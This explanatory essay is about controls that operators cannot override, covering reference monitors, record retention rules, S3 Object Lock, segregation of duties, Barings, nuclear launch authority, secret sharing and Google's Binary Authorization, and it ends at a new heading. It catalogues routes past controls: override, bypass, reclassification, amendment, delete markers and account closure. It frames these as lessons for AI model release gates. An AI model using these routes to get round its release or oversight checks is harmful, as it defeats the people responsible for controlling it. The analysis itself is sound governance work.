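# Release and access controls that operators cannot override in high-risk systems

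## What makes a control one that its operator cannot override?

A control is a mechanism that permits, blocks or records an action according to a rule. Operators can override most controls. A driver can ignore the seat-belt chime, and an office manager can prop open the fire door. Some organisations that run dangerous or valuable systems want controls that operators cannot override, such as a transaction log that bank staff cannot erase, or a weapon lock that opens only when a distant headquarters sends a code. The designers of such controls have chosen not to rely on the operator's judgement or honesty.

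Whether the design succeeds depends on who holds which powers. An operator runs a system day to day, within the limits set by its controls. An administrator can change the system's settings, including those of its controls. The developer is the organisation that designs the system and can issue new versions of it. Root authority is the power to change a control itself, or to appoint the people who can. In a small firm, one person often holds several of these powers, and a lock against the operator is then ineffective because the same person can log in as the administrator and change the lock's settings.

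Many of these controls are release gates, which are checks that a product or model must pass before it goes into use. Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which safeguards each danger requires before the developer uses or releases a model. The value of such a framework depends a good deal on whether anything physically or technically holds the release back.

### The rule, the mechanism and the evidence

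An article on the legal-news site Mondaq distinguishes three things that people call a control, using the example of a promise in many organisations' AI policies that a human will review the system's output. The stated control is the written rule. The operating control is the mechanism that puts the rule into practice. It covers who reviews the output, what they see, how long they have, and whether they can reject an output without being penalised. The evidence of operation is the record that the mechanism ran, such as approvals, overrides, permission settings and version histories.

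It is easy to have one of these without the others. A policy can require approval while the workflow approves everything automatically. A reviewer may have the formal power to reject an output but have several hundred to clear by the end of the day. An approval record may show only that someone's credentials were used at the right time. The article offers analysis and no measurements, but it draws on a distinction auditors have long made between how a control is designed, whether it has been put in place, and whether it works.

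A policy may forbid anyone from overriding a control even though the mechanism allows it. Whether an operator can override the control depends on the mechanism, so an outsider who wants to know has to look at evidence about the mechanism as well as the policy.

### The reference monitor

The classic account of what the mechanism needs comes from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents a specialist panel's work for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences relied on giving all users the same clearance and keeping everyone else out. The panel assumed a malicious user with a legitimate login and the ability to write programs. Such a user could modify the operating system to suspend its security checks.

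The proposed answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every request a program makes for a file, a device or another program against a table. The rows list the subjects (users and programs), the columns list the objects they might request, and each cell records whether that subject may read, write to or run that object. An authority that the user cannot control decides what goes in the cells. Anderson set three conditions for the checking mechanism.

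- Every request must go through it. If designers exempt some programs for speed or convenience, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two conditions themselves. Otherwise an attacker only needs to get an exempt program to do the work.
- Nobody can tamper with it. Anderson thought this one obvious. A check that the user can rewrite permits whatever the user likes.
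- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without this, nobody can know whether it works correctly in all cases or whether every request really reaches it.

Trying to break into the system is no substitute for the last condition. "Tiger teams" of the time tried to break into computers, and every attempt known to the panel had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown, since the team might have missed something.

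The report's example of a failure is the Honeywell HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But a program had to call the operating system even to read input or write output, and most of the operating system ran in a privileged state with the memory check off. That broke the first condition. If the operating system is itself counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, including supporting software, and nobody could analyse all of it. Nor was it safe from tampering, since several penetration exercises had already succeeded. Anderson added that a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system.

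A system that meets all three conditions can still fail, because they depend on assumptions that Anderson listed: the system correctly identifies its users, somebody guards the building and the communication lines, and the hardware works. Even a flawless reference monitor gives a thief with a manager's password the manager's access. The report also described a gap that matters more for overrides. Manufacturers maintained nearly all software at the time, and a customer had no way to guarantee that the manufacturer had not left a "trap door", a hidden means of suspending the checks. The panel proposed having fully vetted people write the security functions in a secure environment, but this still requires trusting those people.

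These conditions also apply outside computing. A shop's rule that two people count the takings meets them if no cash leaves the shop uncounted, if the two people cannot edit the count sheet afterwards, and if the procedure is short enough for an auditor to follow from start to finish.

### Four ways past a control

Suppose a firm's payment software holds any supplier invoice above £10,000 until a finance manager approves it. This is a simple case of segregation of duties, dividing a task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve or conceal it. A clerk who wants a £15,000 invoice paid today has four ways to bypass that approval, some of which require another person's help.

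An override uses a power to set aside the control's decision, with or without permission, as when the finance director presses an emergency button that releases held payments. A bypass reaches the same result by a route where nobody applies the control. For example, the clerk pays with the company credit card, so the payment software never receives the invoice. Reclassification declares that the case falls outside the rule, as when the clerk enters the £15,000 as a customer refund and the rule covers only supplier invoices. Amendment changes the rule itself. If an administrator raises the threshold to £20,000, the payment complies with the rule and goes through.

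Anderson's conditions deal unevenly with bypass, amendment and reclassification. Requiring every request to go through the mechanism addresses bypass. Protection against tampering rules out unauthorised amendment, but an authorised amendment violates none of the conditions. Nor do the conditions prevent reclassification, because a mechanism that is complete, untouched and proven correct can still pass the payment after checking a false description against the right rule. The Mondaq article notes a related limit in AI policies that require extra review for "high-risk" uses, which is that the review applies only to systems the organisation has identified as high-risk. Whoever decides the classification therefore holds some of the power that the rule was meant to take away.

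### Resisting alteration and revealing it

A tamper-resistant mechanism or record is built to be difficult to alter. A tamper-evident one may be easy to alter, but altering it leaves a trace that others can see, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities, to keep business records, many of them for three years. By 2003, some firms had deleted emails that they should have kept. The rule required "non-rewriteable" and "non-erasable" storage, and firms asked whether this limited them to media such as optical discs. Vendors had described systems with codes that nobody could turn off. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) allowed ordinary rewritable disks, provided that hardware and software codes built into the system prevented any change until the retention period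 ended.

The SEC rejected systems that relied on passwords or approval policies, because these only lower the risk that someone erases a record. It also rejected digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a record's content, because they reveal a change only after the original is gone. The SEC thought it prudent to keep any record permanently if it arrived without an end date, which stops anyone from avoiding retention by leaving the date blank.

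Nineteen years later the regulator loosened the rule. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that a firm may now choose between unerasable storage and a complete time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every modification and deletion, when it happened and who made it, and must let the firm re-create the original. That last requirement answers the objection to fingerprints. Many firms benefit because they can use the record systems they already run for business.

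The audit trail, however, is useless as evidence if the same administrator can alter both the records and the trail. Theft of that administrator's password would then be a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats several safeguards at once. Detecting tampering requires a record that the suspect cannot change, even if it is only a copy held by someone else.

### Five grades of control

Mechanisms also differ in what a person must do to proceed despite them. The software company HashiCorp sells Sentinel, a policy system that can check proposed changes to a firm's computing infrastructure against written policies. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* describes three levels of enforcement. Adding two arrangements from elsewhere gives a five-level scale, from weakest to strongest.

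1. A warning. The person sees a message and carries on. Sentinel calls this level "advisory", and it is the default.
2. An override with a recorded reason. The person who hits the block can set it aside but has to leave a name and an explanation. Break-glass access is a close relative for emergencies: anyone entitled may use it at once, and the organisation always records and reviews the use.
3. An override by a second person. Sentinel's "soft mandatory" level can work like this. In Terraform Cloud, its hosted service, HashiCorp offered the override only to users with a permission for it. Whether that makes a real second person depends on who has the permission. Multi-party approval, under which an action needs the consent of a set number of people, such as three of five, takes the idea further.
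4. An override only by an outside party. The cloud-storage company Wasabi lets a customer lock its retention settings, after which only Wasabi's customer support can unlock them.
5. A hard stop, a block that nobody on the spot can set aside. Under Sentinel's "hard mandatory" level the check must pass, and the only way round it is to remove the policy.

Removing a policy counts as amending it, and even the top grade does not determine who can do that. In Sentinel, the operator may be close to having that power, because whoever deploys a policy chooses its grade, which is not written in the policy itself. The same rule against deploying software outside business hours can therefore be a warning in one department and a hard stop in the next, and someone who reads only the rule cannot tell which. A higher grade is not always better, since an emergency may call for the very act that the control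 blocks.

### A worked case: Amazon S3 Object Lock

Object Lock, a feature of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) storage service S3, lets a customer lock a version of a stored file, or "object", until a chosen date. The customer keeps versioning switched on, so saving a new file under an old name leaves the earlier version in place. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes, one that some users can override and one that, on a first reading, nobody can.

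In governance mode, ordinary users cannot delete or overwrite the locked version or change its lock. Users with a special permission can, if their request also includes a line stating that it is meant to bypass the lock. This requirement would make bypassing the lock a deliberate act, but AWS's web console adds the line by default. The few staff who hold the permission can therefore delete the version there by clicking delete, without involving a second person or giving a reason.

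A firm can strengthen this with a legal hold, a separate lock with no end date. AWS suggests that a legal team manage the holds while the IT team keeps its usual storage permissions. This separates the duties as long as nobody in IT also has permission to lift a hold. AWS expects most customers to use governance mode because most have no legal duty to store records this way.

In compliance mode, no user, not even the root user (the account's master login), can delete or overwrite the locked version before its retention period ends. Nobody can change the mode or shorten the period, although users with the right permission can lengthen it.

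Even this lock does not stop users from saving a newer version on top of the locked one, or from issuing a simple delete, a request that does not specify a version. S3 then reports success and puts a "delete marker" on top, which AWS notes removes no data. The locked version is still there for anyone who looks through the older versions, but the marker is now the current version, so a program that asks for the file in the ordinary way will not get it. A simple delete may therefore be enough to hide a record if nobody checks the older versions.

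AWS says the only way to delete a compliance-mode object early is to delete the account it belongs to. This is a fairly ordinary procedure. The root user of a standalone account signs in, chooses to close the account and types the account number to confirm. If the account is one of several in an organisation, the organisation's management account can also close it. For 90 days the customer can have the account reopened by contacting AWS support and paying any outstanding balance. After that, AWS permanently deletes the content, except for trails from CloudTrail, its activity-logging service.

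The root user cannot delete an individual locked record but can destroy all of them, along with everything else in the account, by closing the account and waiting three months. The delay and the loss of everything else still offer some protection. An employee who wants to hide one bad trade is unlikely to shut down the firm's entire account to do it, and colleagues would notice when their services stopped. However, AWS sends its confirmation of the closure to the root user's own email address, so the message offers little protection if the root user is the culprit.

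AWS's position is unique because its software enforces the lock. An AWS support engineer wrote on the company's help forum that strict privacy and security policies keep AWS engineers from accessing customers' data, and that AWS therefore cannot alter it. This describes a policy without showing that it works in practice, and a forum answer is weak evidence. AWS can also release new versions of S3, and no customer setting can prevent it from doing so.

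A label such as "non-erasable" does not show that operators cannot override a control either. The consultancy Cohasset Associates assessed Object Lock against the SEC's record-keeping rule. The storage vendor Scality (2026) points out that Cohasset also accepted governance mode as non-erasable, given compensating controls, even though some users can delete records in that mode.

In compliance mode, no user of the account, including root, can delete or overwrite a locked version before its retention date by sending a request to S3. The management account can still delete the record by acting on the account itself. A claim that someone "cannot override" a control is therefore complete only when it names the party, the act and the layer of the system, because changing any of them can change the answer. If an AI developer announces that nobody can release a model without the safety team's approval,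 it has named the act but hasn't said whether "nobody" includes the chief executive, or whether the deployment software enforces the approval or only a written policy requires it.

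## How does dividing authority among several people work, and how much protection does it buy?

When one person holds too many powers over a system, the usual remedy is to divide them among several people, so that one dishonest or careless person cannot do much harm alone. How well this works depends on whether those people act independently, which is harder to arrange than it looks.

Multi-party approval requires several people to approve the same decision, as when two directors sign a cheque, while segregation of duties gives different people different parts of a job. In a firm's purchasing, for instance, one employee requests the goods, another places the order, another accepts the delivery and another authorises the payment. A buyer who invents an order then needs a storekeeper willing to falsely confirm the delivery. The storekeeper sees whether the goods arrived, whereas two directors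 may both rely on the same invoice.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protecting data. One, "separation of privilege", holds that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. Different people, programs or organisations can keep the two keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people both give the correct command.

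Saltzer and Schroeder also raised a problem that applies to every scheme of this kind. A manager who wants to know whether an employee, O'Hara, can access file X must check more than whether O'Hara's name is on the file's access list, because O'Hara might be able to change the list, or change who may change it, and so on up. A two-key lock has the same weakness if one keyholder also has root authority and can cut new keys or appoint the other keyholder.

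### Clark and Wilson's nine rules

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned bookkeepers' practice into a specification for software. Military computer security was mostly about who could read secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses cared more about whether their records were correct. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted Clark and Wilson's paper in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

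In their model, a "constrained data item" is a record that the policy protects, such as an account balance. A "transformation procedure" is a program that changes such records, for example by debiting one account and crediting another with the same amount. An "integrity verification procedure" checks that the records are valid at a given moment, as an auditor does by balancing the books and comparing them with the outside world. All other data, including whatever a clerk types, is unconstrained.

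People have to certify five things:

- C1: The verification procedure really does establish that all protected records are valid when it runs.
- C2: Every transformation procedure turns valid records into valid records. The security officer lists which records each procedure may change.
- C3: The list of who may run which procedure keeps duties properly separated.
- C4: Every transformation procedure writes to a log that it can only add to, with enough detail for someone to reconstruct what happened.
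- C5: A procedure that takes in unconstrained data either converts it into valid records or rejects it.

The system has to enforce four more:

- E1: Only certified procedures may change protected records, and only the records listed for them.
- E2: Each user may run only the procedures listed for that user, on the records listed.
- E3: The system authenticates every user who tries to run a procedure.
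- E4: Only the person who certifies procedures may change the lists, and that person may not run the procedures.

The argument for the model works like a proof by induction. The records are valid when the verification procedure runs, each certified procedure keeps them valid, and nothing else can change them. They therefore remain valid after any number of transactions, provided the system runs the procedures one at a time.

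C3 covers segregation of duties, and it requires a person to judge whether the list kept by the software separates duties sensibly. If the security officer lets one clerk both add suppliers and approve their invoices, the software will enforce that bad list as strictly as a good one.

E4 partly solves the O'Hara problem because the person who can edit the permissions cannot use them. Clark and Wilson called the link E4 makes the critical feature of the model. But the person editing permissions could still enrol a friend. Clark and Wilson also wanted security products to split the officer's job, so that whoever adds users does not also write the rules for them.

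They admitted that certification is complex and error-prone, and that someone must repeat it after every program change. They hoped to move as much of it as possible into enforcement. William Murray, a colleague of Wilson's, described an IBM system that had already done some of this. The Advanced Administrative System served tens of thousands of users, mostly in sales and marketing. Its programmers worked on a separate system with test data, and enrolment controls stopped them from becoming users of the live one. A function called the Conflict Matrix enforced separation of duties in software.

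Murray also reported a problem caused by making separation too rigid. To keep duties apart, some applications on the same system set people's powers according to fixed facts that couldn't both be true of one person, such as working at headquarters or in the field. When someone's job required both sets of powers, managers innocently gave that person two user IDs, and the software treated the IDs as belonging to two employees.

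### One man on both sides at Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of trading run by Nick Leeson at a subsidiary in Singapore. A trading firm normally has a front office, which makes the trades, and a back office, which settles and records them. The back office discovers improper bets when it checks a trader's account of the day against the exchange's, but Leeson was in charge of both offices.

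Leeson's authorised business was arbitrage, exploiting small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which should have carried little risk. He was instead making large one-way bets on Japanese shares and bonds. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), he altered the number and details of his transactions and hid the losses in secret accounts.

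Kenneth Clarke, the British finance minister, gave Parliament the official inquiry's figures (Hansard, 1995). The hidden loss was over £20 million at the end of 1993, over £200 million a year later and £827 million after the collapse. The bank's recorded capital was about £350 million, so it might have survived if someone had found the losses at the end of 1994. Its draft accounts for that year showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million.

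In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors warned that controls "could be overridden by the general manager", Leeson (Mahmood, 1995, *The Role of the Regulators in the Collapse of Barings*). They thought the individual controls were satisfactory but recommended that he give up running the back office. Barings did not act on this, and it collapsed six months after the warning.

Several other people were in a position to stop Leeson, so the missing separation of duties does not fully explain Barings' collapse. The London office supplied most of the money. It believed it was lending more than £300 million to clients, against collateral of only about £31 million, and its credit committee never formally reviewed the loans. Nobody in London checked the requests for funds against a known trading position. Leeson reported to several managers, and none of them took responsibility for him. The outside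 auditors in Singapore judged the controls satisfactory.

London had relied mostly on information from Leeson's own office. The inquiry thought that anyone who examined this information would have found it meaningless, but a layer of review adds little if the reviewers accept the suspect's account. Changing job titles in Singapore would not have been enough either, because a settlement clerk who reported to Leeson as general manager would have had to challenge the person who decided the clerk's pay.

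### What the two-person rule does not do

The best-known example of divided authority is the launch crew for a nuclear missile. According to the popular-science site IFLScience, a launch order includes authentication codes and the combinations to locked safes at the crew's site. The safes hold more codes, which must match the ones in the order. Two operators have to verify the match, and neither can fire alone. Some weapons also have coded locks.

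A matching code shows only that the order came through the proper channel, and the crew's job doesn't include judging whether the order is a good idea. In the United States, the decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to the president alone. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 policy, which the Department of Defense reaffirmed in 2024.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president orders a nuclear strike by picking an option, identifying himself with codes that he reportedly carries on a card, and sending the order. The senior military adviser helps to authenticate the order and to make sure the president understands the consequences. The president does not need the adviser's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must obey only legal orders, but the agency expects doubts about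 legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

The two-person rule protects well against a mad lieutenant but not at all against a mad president, because the system requires two people to act at the bottom and only one at the top. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes the same distinction between past reforms, which guarded against rogue commanders and mistakes, and today's proposals, which aim to prevent an unwise first strike.

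One argument for leaving the president with sole authority is that an attack would allow little time to decide. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines in perhaps half that. Some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. If the order needed a second person's consent, an enemy could also prevent retaliation by killing or cutting off either of them. Critics reply that this justifies sole authority only when the country is under attack. A president considering a first strike usually has time to consult, and I find it hard to see how the need for speed counts against requiring a second signature in that case.

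A single decision-maker may also be unable to act when needed. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff cut off his clothes and threw them away with his nuclear code card in a pocket. Knight-Boyle reports that the FBI later recovered the card from a hospital bin.

### Three of five, and how to split a secret

Requiring everyone's consent makes a system fragile, so many organisations use a k-of-n rule, which requires approval from any k of the n approvers. Usually a program counts the approvals, so any administrator who can edit the program or the list of approvers can bypass the rule.

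*How to Share a Secret* (1979), by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, removes the need for the counting program. It shows how to split a key among n people so that any k of them can rebuild it, while k − 1 of them learn nothing about it. In a three-of-five scheme, a dealer chooses a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret, then gives each person a different point elsewhere on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three people can reconstruct the curve and find the secret.

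In a small example, the secret is 11 and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. The dealer picks two random numbers, say 4 and 3, and forms the curve 11 + 4x + 3x². Each of the five holders receives the remainder at one value of x, from 1 to 5. At x = 1 the curve equals 18, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the first holder's share is 1. The other four shares are 14, 16, 7 and 4.

Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 meet. For those positions, the secret is three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third. That is 3 − 42 + 16 = −23, and adding 34 (twice 17) gives 11.

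If only holders 1 and 2 meet, they can work out only that the secret is the third share plus 12. The third share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each would give a different secret. All 17 secrets remain equally likely, so the pair know no more than a stranger. Real systems use enormous numbers in place of 17 because a secret with only 17 possible values is easy to guess.

The scheme has practical limits. The dealer knows the whole secret at the start. When three holders combine their shares, whoever runs the calculation has the complete key and could keep a copy to use later without anyone's consent. Threshold signature schemes avoid this by letting each holder contribute part of a signature without assembling the key. Neither method ensures that the holders think about what they are approving.

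### What the numbers look like

Suppose a company releases a product only if three of five named people approve. Each is corrupt with probability 0.02 and absent with probability 0.1, all independently. For simplicity, corrupt approvers always turn up and approve a bad release, honest ones always refuse it, and only absences can block a good one.

A bad release needs at least three corrupt approvers. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the main term in the probability of a bad release is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², and the total probability is about 0.00008. The system is unavailable when at least three people are absent, which has a probability of about 0.009.

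The last column of the table adds a 0.01 chance of a single event that sways every approver at once. For example, the chief executive might pressure all of them, or they might all read the same false test report.

| Approvals needed | Bad action passes | System unavailable | Bad action passes, with shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.030 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.0004 | 0.19 | 0.010 |
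| 1 of 5 | 0.096 | 0.00001 | 0.105 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.014 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00008 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.000000003 | 0.41 | 0.010 |

If approvers are independent, a three-of-five rule is safer than a two-of-two rule and leaves the system available more often. It is also about 260 times safer than a single approver. When the shared event is included, it is only about three times safer than a single approver. Requiring all five signatures then adds almost no safety and leaves the system unavailable 41% of the time.

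The probabilities are invented, but whenever a shared failure is much more likely than several separate failures at once, it accounts for nearly all the risk. People may also conspire, and fraud examiners report that many of their cases involve more than one person.

### Do second checkers check?

Hospitals are a good test of divided authority because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. If each nurse misses 30% of errors and they check independently, together they should miss only 9%.

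*Double Checking the Administration of Medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) reviewed 16 articles and found only one randomised trial in a real clinical setting. In that trial, having a second person check medicines cut errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines given, a real but modest fall of 29%. The review concluded that there was too little evidence to support or refute double-checking.

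Eight years later, Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors*, reviewed 13 studies, ten of them observational. Of the three they rated as good quality, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. Compliance with double-checking ranged from 52% to 97%. They too concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show whether double-checking reduces errors.

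In *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines on children's wards, including 3,563 doses that required a double-check. In 3,296 cases the check was "primed", meaning that the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer or had other cues to it. Only 36 checks were independent. The researchers found no significant link between the mandatory checks and errors.

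In this study, a rule requiring two checkers rarely produced two separate checks, so the study provides very little evidence about independent double-checking. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked without being required to, but this may be because careful nurses are more likely to ask for a check.

Many software firms also require a second programmer to review each change, but these reviews can be cursory. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh and colleagues (2014) looked for signs of cursory review in three large open-source projects, such as hasty approvals and approvals without discussion. They estimated that components with poor review participation had up to five extra defects after release. This is a correlation, and rushed teams may write worse code as well as review it badly.

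Even reviewers who make an effort can miss the same flaws. Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. A flaw that is hard for one reviewer to see is probably hard for the next one too, so multiplying their miss rates makes the review look better than it is.

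### More guards, less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure.

Adding guards can increase risk, because each new guard might be an insider. Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984. If any one of five guards can let a thief in, the guard force is a one-of-five system, which the table shows is nearly five times as risky as a single guard. Approval schemes can become riskier in the same way. If a company expands its pool of approvers from five to ten for convenience but still requires only three approvals, the chance of a bad approval rises from about 0.00008 to 0.0009.

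People also check less carefully when they think someone else is checking too. Suppose a lone checker catches 90% of errors, but each of two checkers catches only 60% because each relies on the other. Together they miss 16% of errors, while the lone checker misses 10%.

Finally, people who feel safer take more risks. A site manager with twice as many guards may agree to store more dangerous material. In the papers that Katzke and Ruthberg collected, Murray had already made a milder version of Sagan's argument, saying that in business systems, extra people and steps beyond a certain point only add complexity, which can cause errors or hide them.

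Sagan's argument shows that redundancy can backfire, but not that it usually does. The insider problem is severe when one person can do the damage alone, but much smaller when three must agree. Slacking cancels the benefit only when it is quite bad. In the example above, two checkers still catch more errors than one working alone, as long as each catches more than about 68% of errors and they fail independently.

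### Making approvers less alike

If shared failures are the main risk, it makes more sense to reduce them than to require more signatures. In the three-of-five example, cutting the chance of the shared event from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the overall risk about ninefold, while requiring five signatures instead of three hardly changes it.

One method is to rotate approvers. Suppose two people in a pool of ten are corrupt and a request needs two approvals. If the requester can choose the approvers, a bad request always passes. If the system picks them at random, the request passes one time in 45. Resubmitting weakens this protection, since about 30 attempts give an even chance of drawing the corrupt pair, so refusals need to stay on the record. Rotation can also bring in newcomers who may not know the work well enough to notice something odd.

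Separate reporting lines make it harder for one boss to direct everyone who shares authority. If Leeson's back office had answered to someone in London, he could not have ordered its staff to hide a trade. But reporting lines usually meet somewhere, often at the chief executive, and separation below that level does not protect against pressure from the top.

The most promising method is to give reviewers different evidence. A second nurse can work out the dose from the prescription before hearing the first nurse's figure. A settlement clerk can get the day's trades from the exchange rather than from the trader. Murray described an order system that automatically sent a summary to the customer, who knew what he had ordered. The clerk who entered the order could not block the summary.

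But independent evidence often arrives after the action it is meant to check. A customer sees the summary after the clerk has entered the order, and a storekeeper counts the boxes after the supplier has sent them. Murray cited an estimate that a typing error cost ten cents to fix immediately, two dollars once it had reached the database, and far more if the firm had already made or shipped the goods. Reviewers need independent evidence before they approve an action that nobody can undo.

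## How is a gate built so that it cannot be skipped?

Careful, independent approvers are no use if a product can reach users without their approval. Anderson's first condition for a security mechanism was that every request must go through it. Large software companies have worked hard to meet this condition because they release new code all day and no manager could watch every release.

Google has published one of the fullest accounts of how to build a gate that cannot be skipped. Its services run on Borg, a system that starts and manages programs across its data centres. Borg handles more than four billion containers (programs packaged with whatever they need to run) a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). Google (2019) first described Binary Authorization for Borg, a check it built to guard against insider risk, which includes both employees who abuse their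 position and outsiders who have stolen an employee's login.

Google later put the main ideas into an open specification called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). In November 2025, version 1.2 added rules for writing and reviewing code to the existing rules for building it into programs (SLSA, 2025).

Suppose an engineer wants to change a program that reads customers' home addresses. The change has to get through five steps before it runs.

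### From a proposed change to a finished program

The engineer first submits the change to a source repository, a shared store that keeps past versions of the code. In the most common type of repository, each version has an identifier computed from its contents, so nobody can later put different code under the same identifier.

A second person then reviews the change. *Binary Authorization for Borg* says that most of Google's code needs approval from at least one engineer other than the author, and that a system's owners must approve changes to it. The highest of the four levels in SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, the version of the code from which a company makes its releases. The author can be one of the two.

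Approval must cover only the final version of a change, so that an author cannot get harmless code approved and then add something else. Approval in one repository must not carry over to another. The system must also show reviewers the change in a readable form, since nobody can judge a picture from a list of altered bytes.

Exceptions are harder to deal with. A company might require review for everything except documentation, and an attacker could submit a malicious program disguised as a help file. This is reclassification, and SLSA's remedy is to remove the exception. Yet its level 4 rules let an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates software libraries automatically. SLSA's list of threats, however, recommends two human reviewers even for changes that robots write. The definition of a trusted robot partly makes up for the missing review, because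 it requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A company that grants the exemption has to make sure this is always true.

SLSA doesn't protect against a reviewer who approves changes without looking at them, and it provides little protection against two colleagues who conspire. It also doesn't guarantee that outside code is trustworthy. Google admits that it often lacks the same review controls for changes that outside developers make to the open-source code it uses.

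The third step is the build, which turns the source code that people read into the binary that computers run. If the author did this on a laptop, the approved source and the released binary could be two different programs. Google's build system therefore runs in a locked-down environment separated from the employees who use it. SLSA grades builds separately from source code:

- At build level 1, a record shows how someone built the program. Forging it is trivial.
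- At build level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which deters people who could lose their jobs for tampering.
- At build level 3, the service also isolates each build from the others and keeps its signing key away from the instructions that the engineer supplies.

The attack on the software company SolarWinds shows why the build needs its own protection. The attackers compromised the build platform and inserted malicious behaviour during each build, so even a perfect review of the source code would have missed it. One defence is to build the program on two independent platforms and compare the results bit by bit. SLSA allows this but doesn't require it, partly because some programs are hard to reproduce exactly. The platforms aren't independent if both run the same build software, because one flaw can then compromise both, which is another common-cause failure. Under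 draft SLSA rules, hardware would also measure the state of the build machine and report signs of tampering.

The fourth step is the signed record of origin, or provenance. It lists the source code, other software, and settings used in the build, and includes a digital fingerprint of the finished binary. The build system signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

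A genuine record can still describe a bad program. If the engineer asks the official build service to build an unreviewed experimental version, the service will produce an accurate, properly signed record of that build. Someone therefore has to list the acceptable repository, branch, build service and settings in advance, and something has to compare each record with that list.

### Why the check belongs where the program runs

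That comparison is the fifth step, and its position is the most important part of the design. If a company put the check at the end of its build process and refused to pass along any program that failed, the check would cover only programs that came through that process. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* warns that an insider could bypass the process, maliciously or by accident, as when a developer puts a test version into live use.

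In a similar attack on Codecov, a company that makes software testing tools, attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file straight to the storage from which customers downloaded the product. SLSA ranks this kind of attack as the most direct because it is the easiest to carry out, and without a defence against it, attackers have little reason to attack the build.

A program can reach a data centre by many routes, but it must be started before it can run, so a check at that point covers every route. In Borg, the system that runs programs in Google's data centres, the central controller checks each program against the policy for its service before starting it. By default, the policy requires that the code can be traced to readable source, that it came from the proper place in the repository, and that the program's settings went through the same review as the code. If the program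 fails the check, Borg doesn't start it, even if the person asking is otherwise entitled to start programs for that service.

If the program passes the check, the controller issues it a certificate that proves its identity to other services. The database of customers' addresses responds only to programs with the right identity. The engineer could still run an unapproved copy on another machine, but without a certificate the copy couldn't read any addresses.

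Checking this late also makes practical sense because the same code may run with customer data in one place and test data in another, and the two deserve different rules. Nobody knows which rules apply until someone tries to run the code.

A check on each program's own record still works when somebody has made a mistake with the company's permissions. The alternative is to set permissions so that the official route is the only one, and then trust whatever arrives. SLSA rejects this because such permissions are almost impossible to get right and keep right. People gain access they shouldn't have, and a configuration that was correct in January may be wrong by June.

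### The emergency flag

During an outage, a developer can bypass Binary Authorization by setting an emergency flag, and run code that nobody has reviewed. The developer must give a justification. The system logs the details, keeps a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. Google's document doesn't describe a second person who must approve the bypass first, so this is a form of break-glass access.

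Google has a good reason for this. The flag is also the backup if Binary Authorization itself fails, since the failure might otherwise block its own fix.

In rare cases a service can also opt out of the check with an adequate justification, and a service without sensitive data may have a looser policy or none. After a program starts, another process checks at least once a day that it still meets the current policy. If it doesn't, the process alerts the service's owners but doesn't stop the program. An insider who used the emergency flag to copy the address database would probably be questioned afterwards, but would already have the data.

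All of this comes from Google, and Lees and Chuvakin are partly promoting a version that Google sells to customers. They do not report how often employees use the emergency flag or how many attacks the check has stopped. One lesson is still believable because it is mildly embarrassing to Google. The company began by only monitoring violations, and its staff ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. It now usually enforces the rules on new projects from the start.

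### What administrators can do on GitHub

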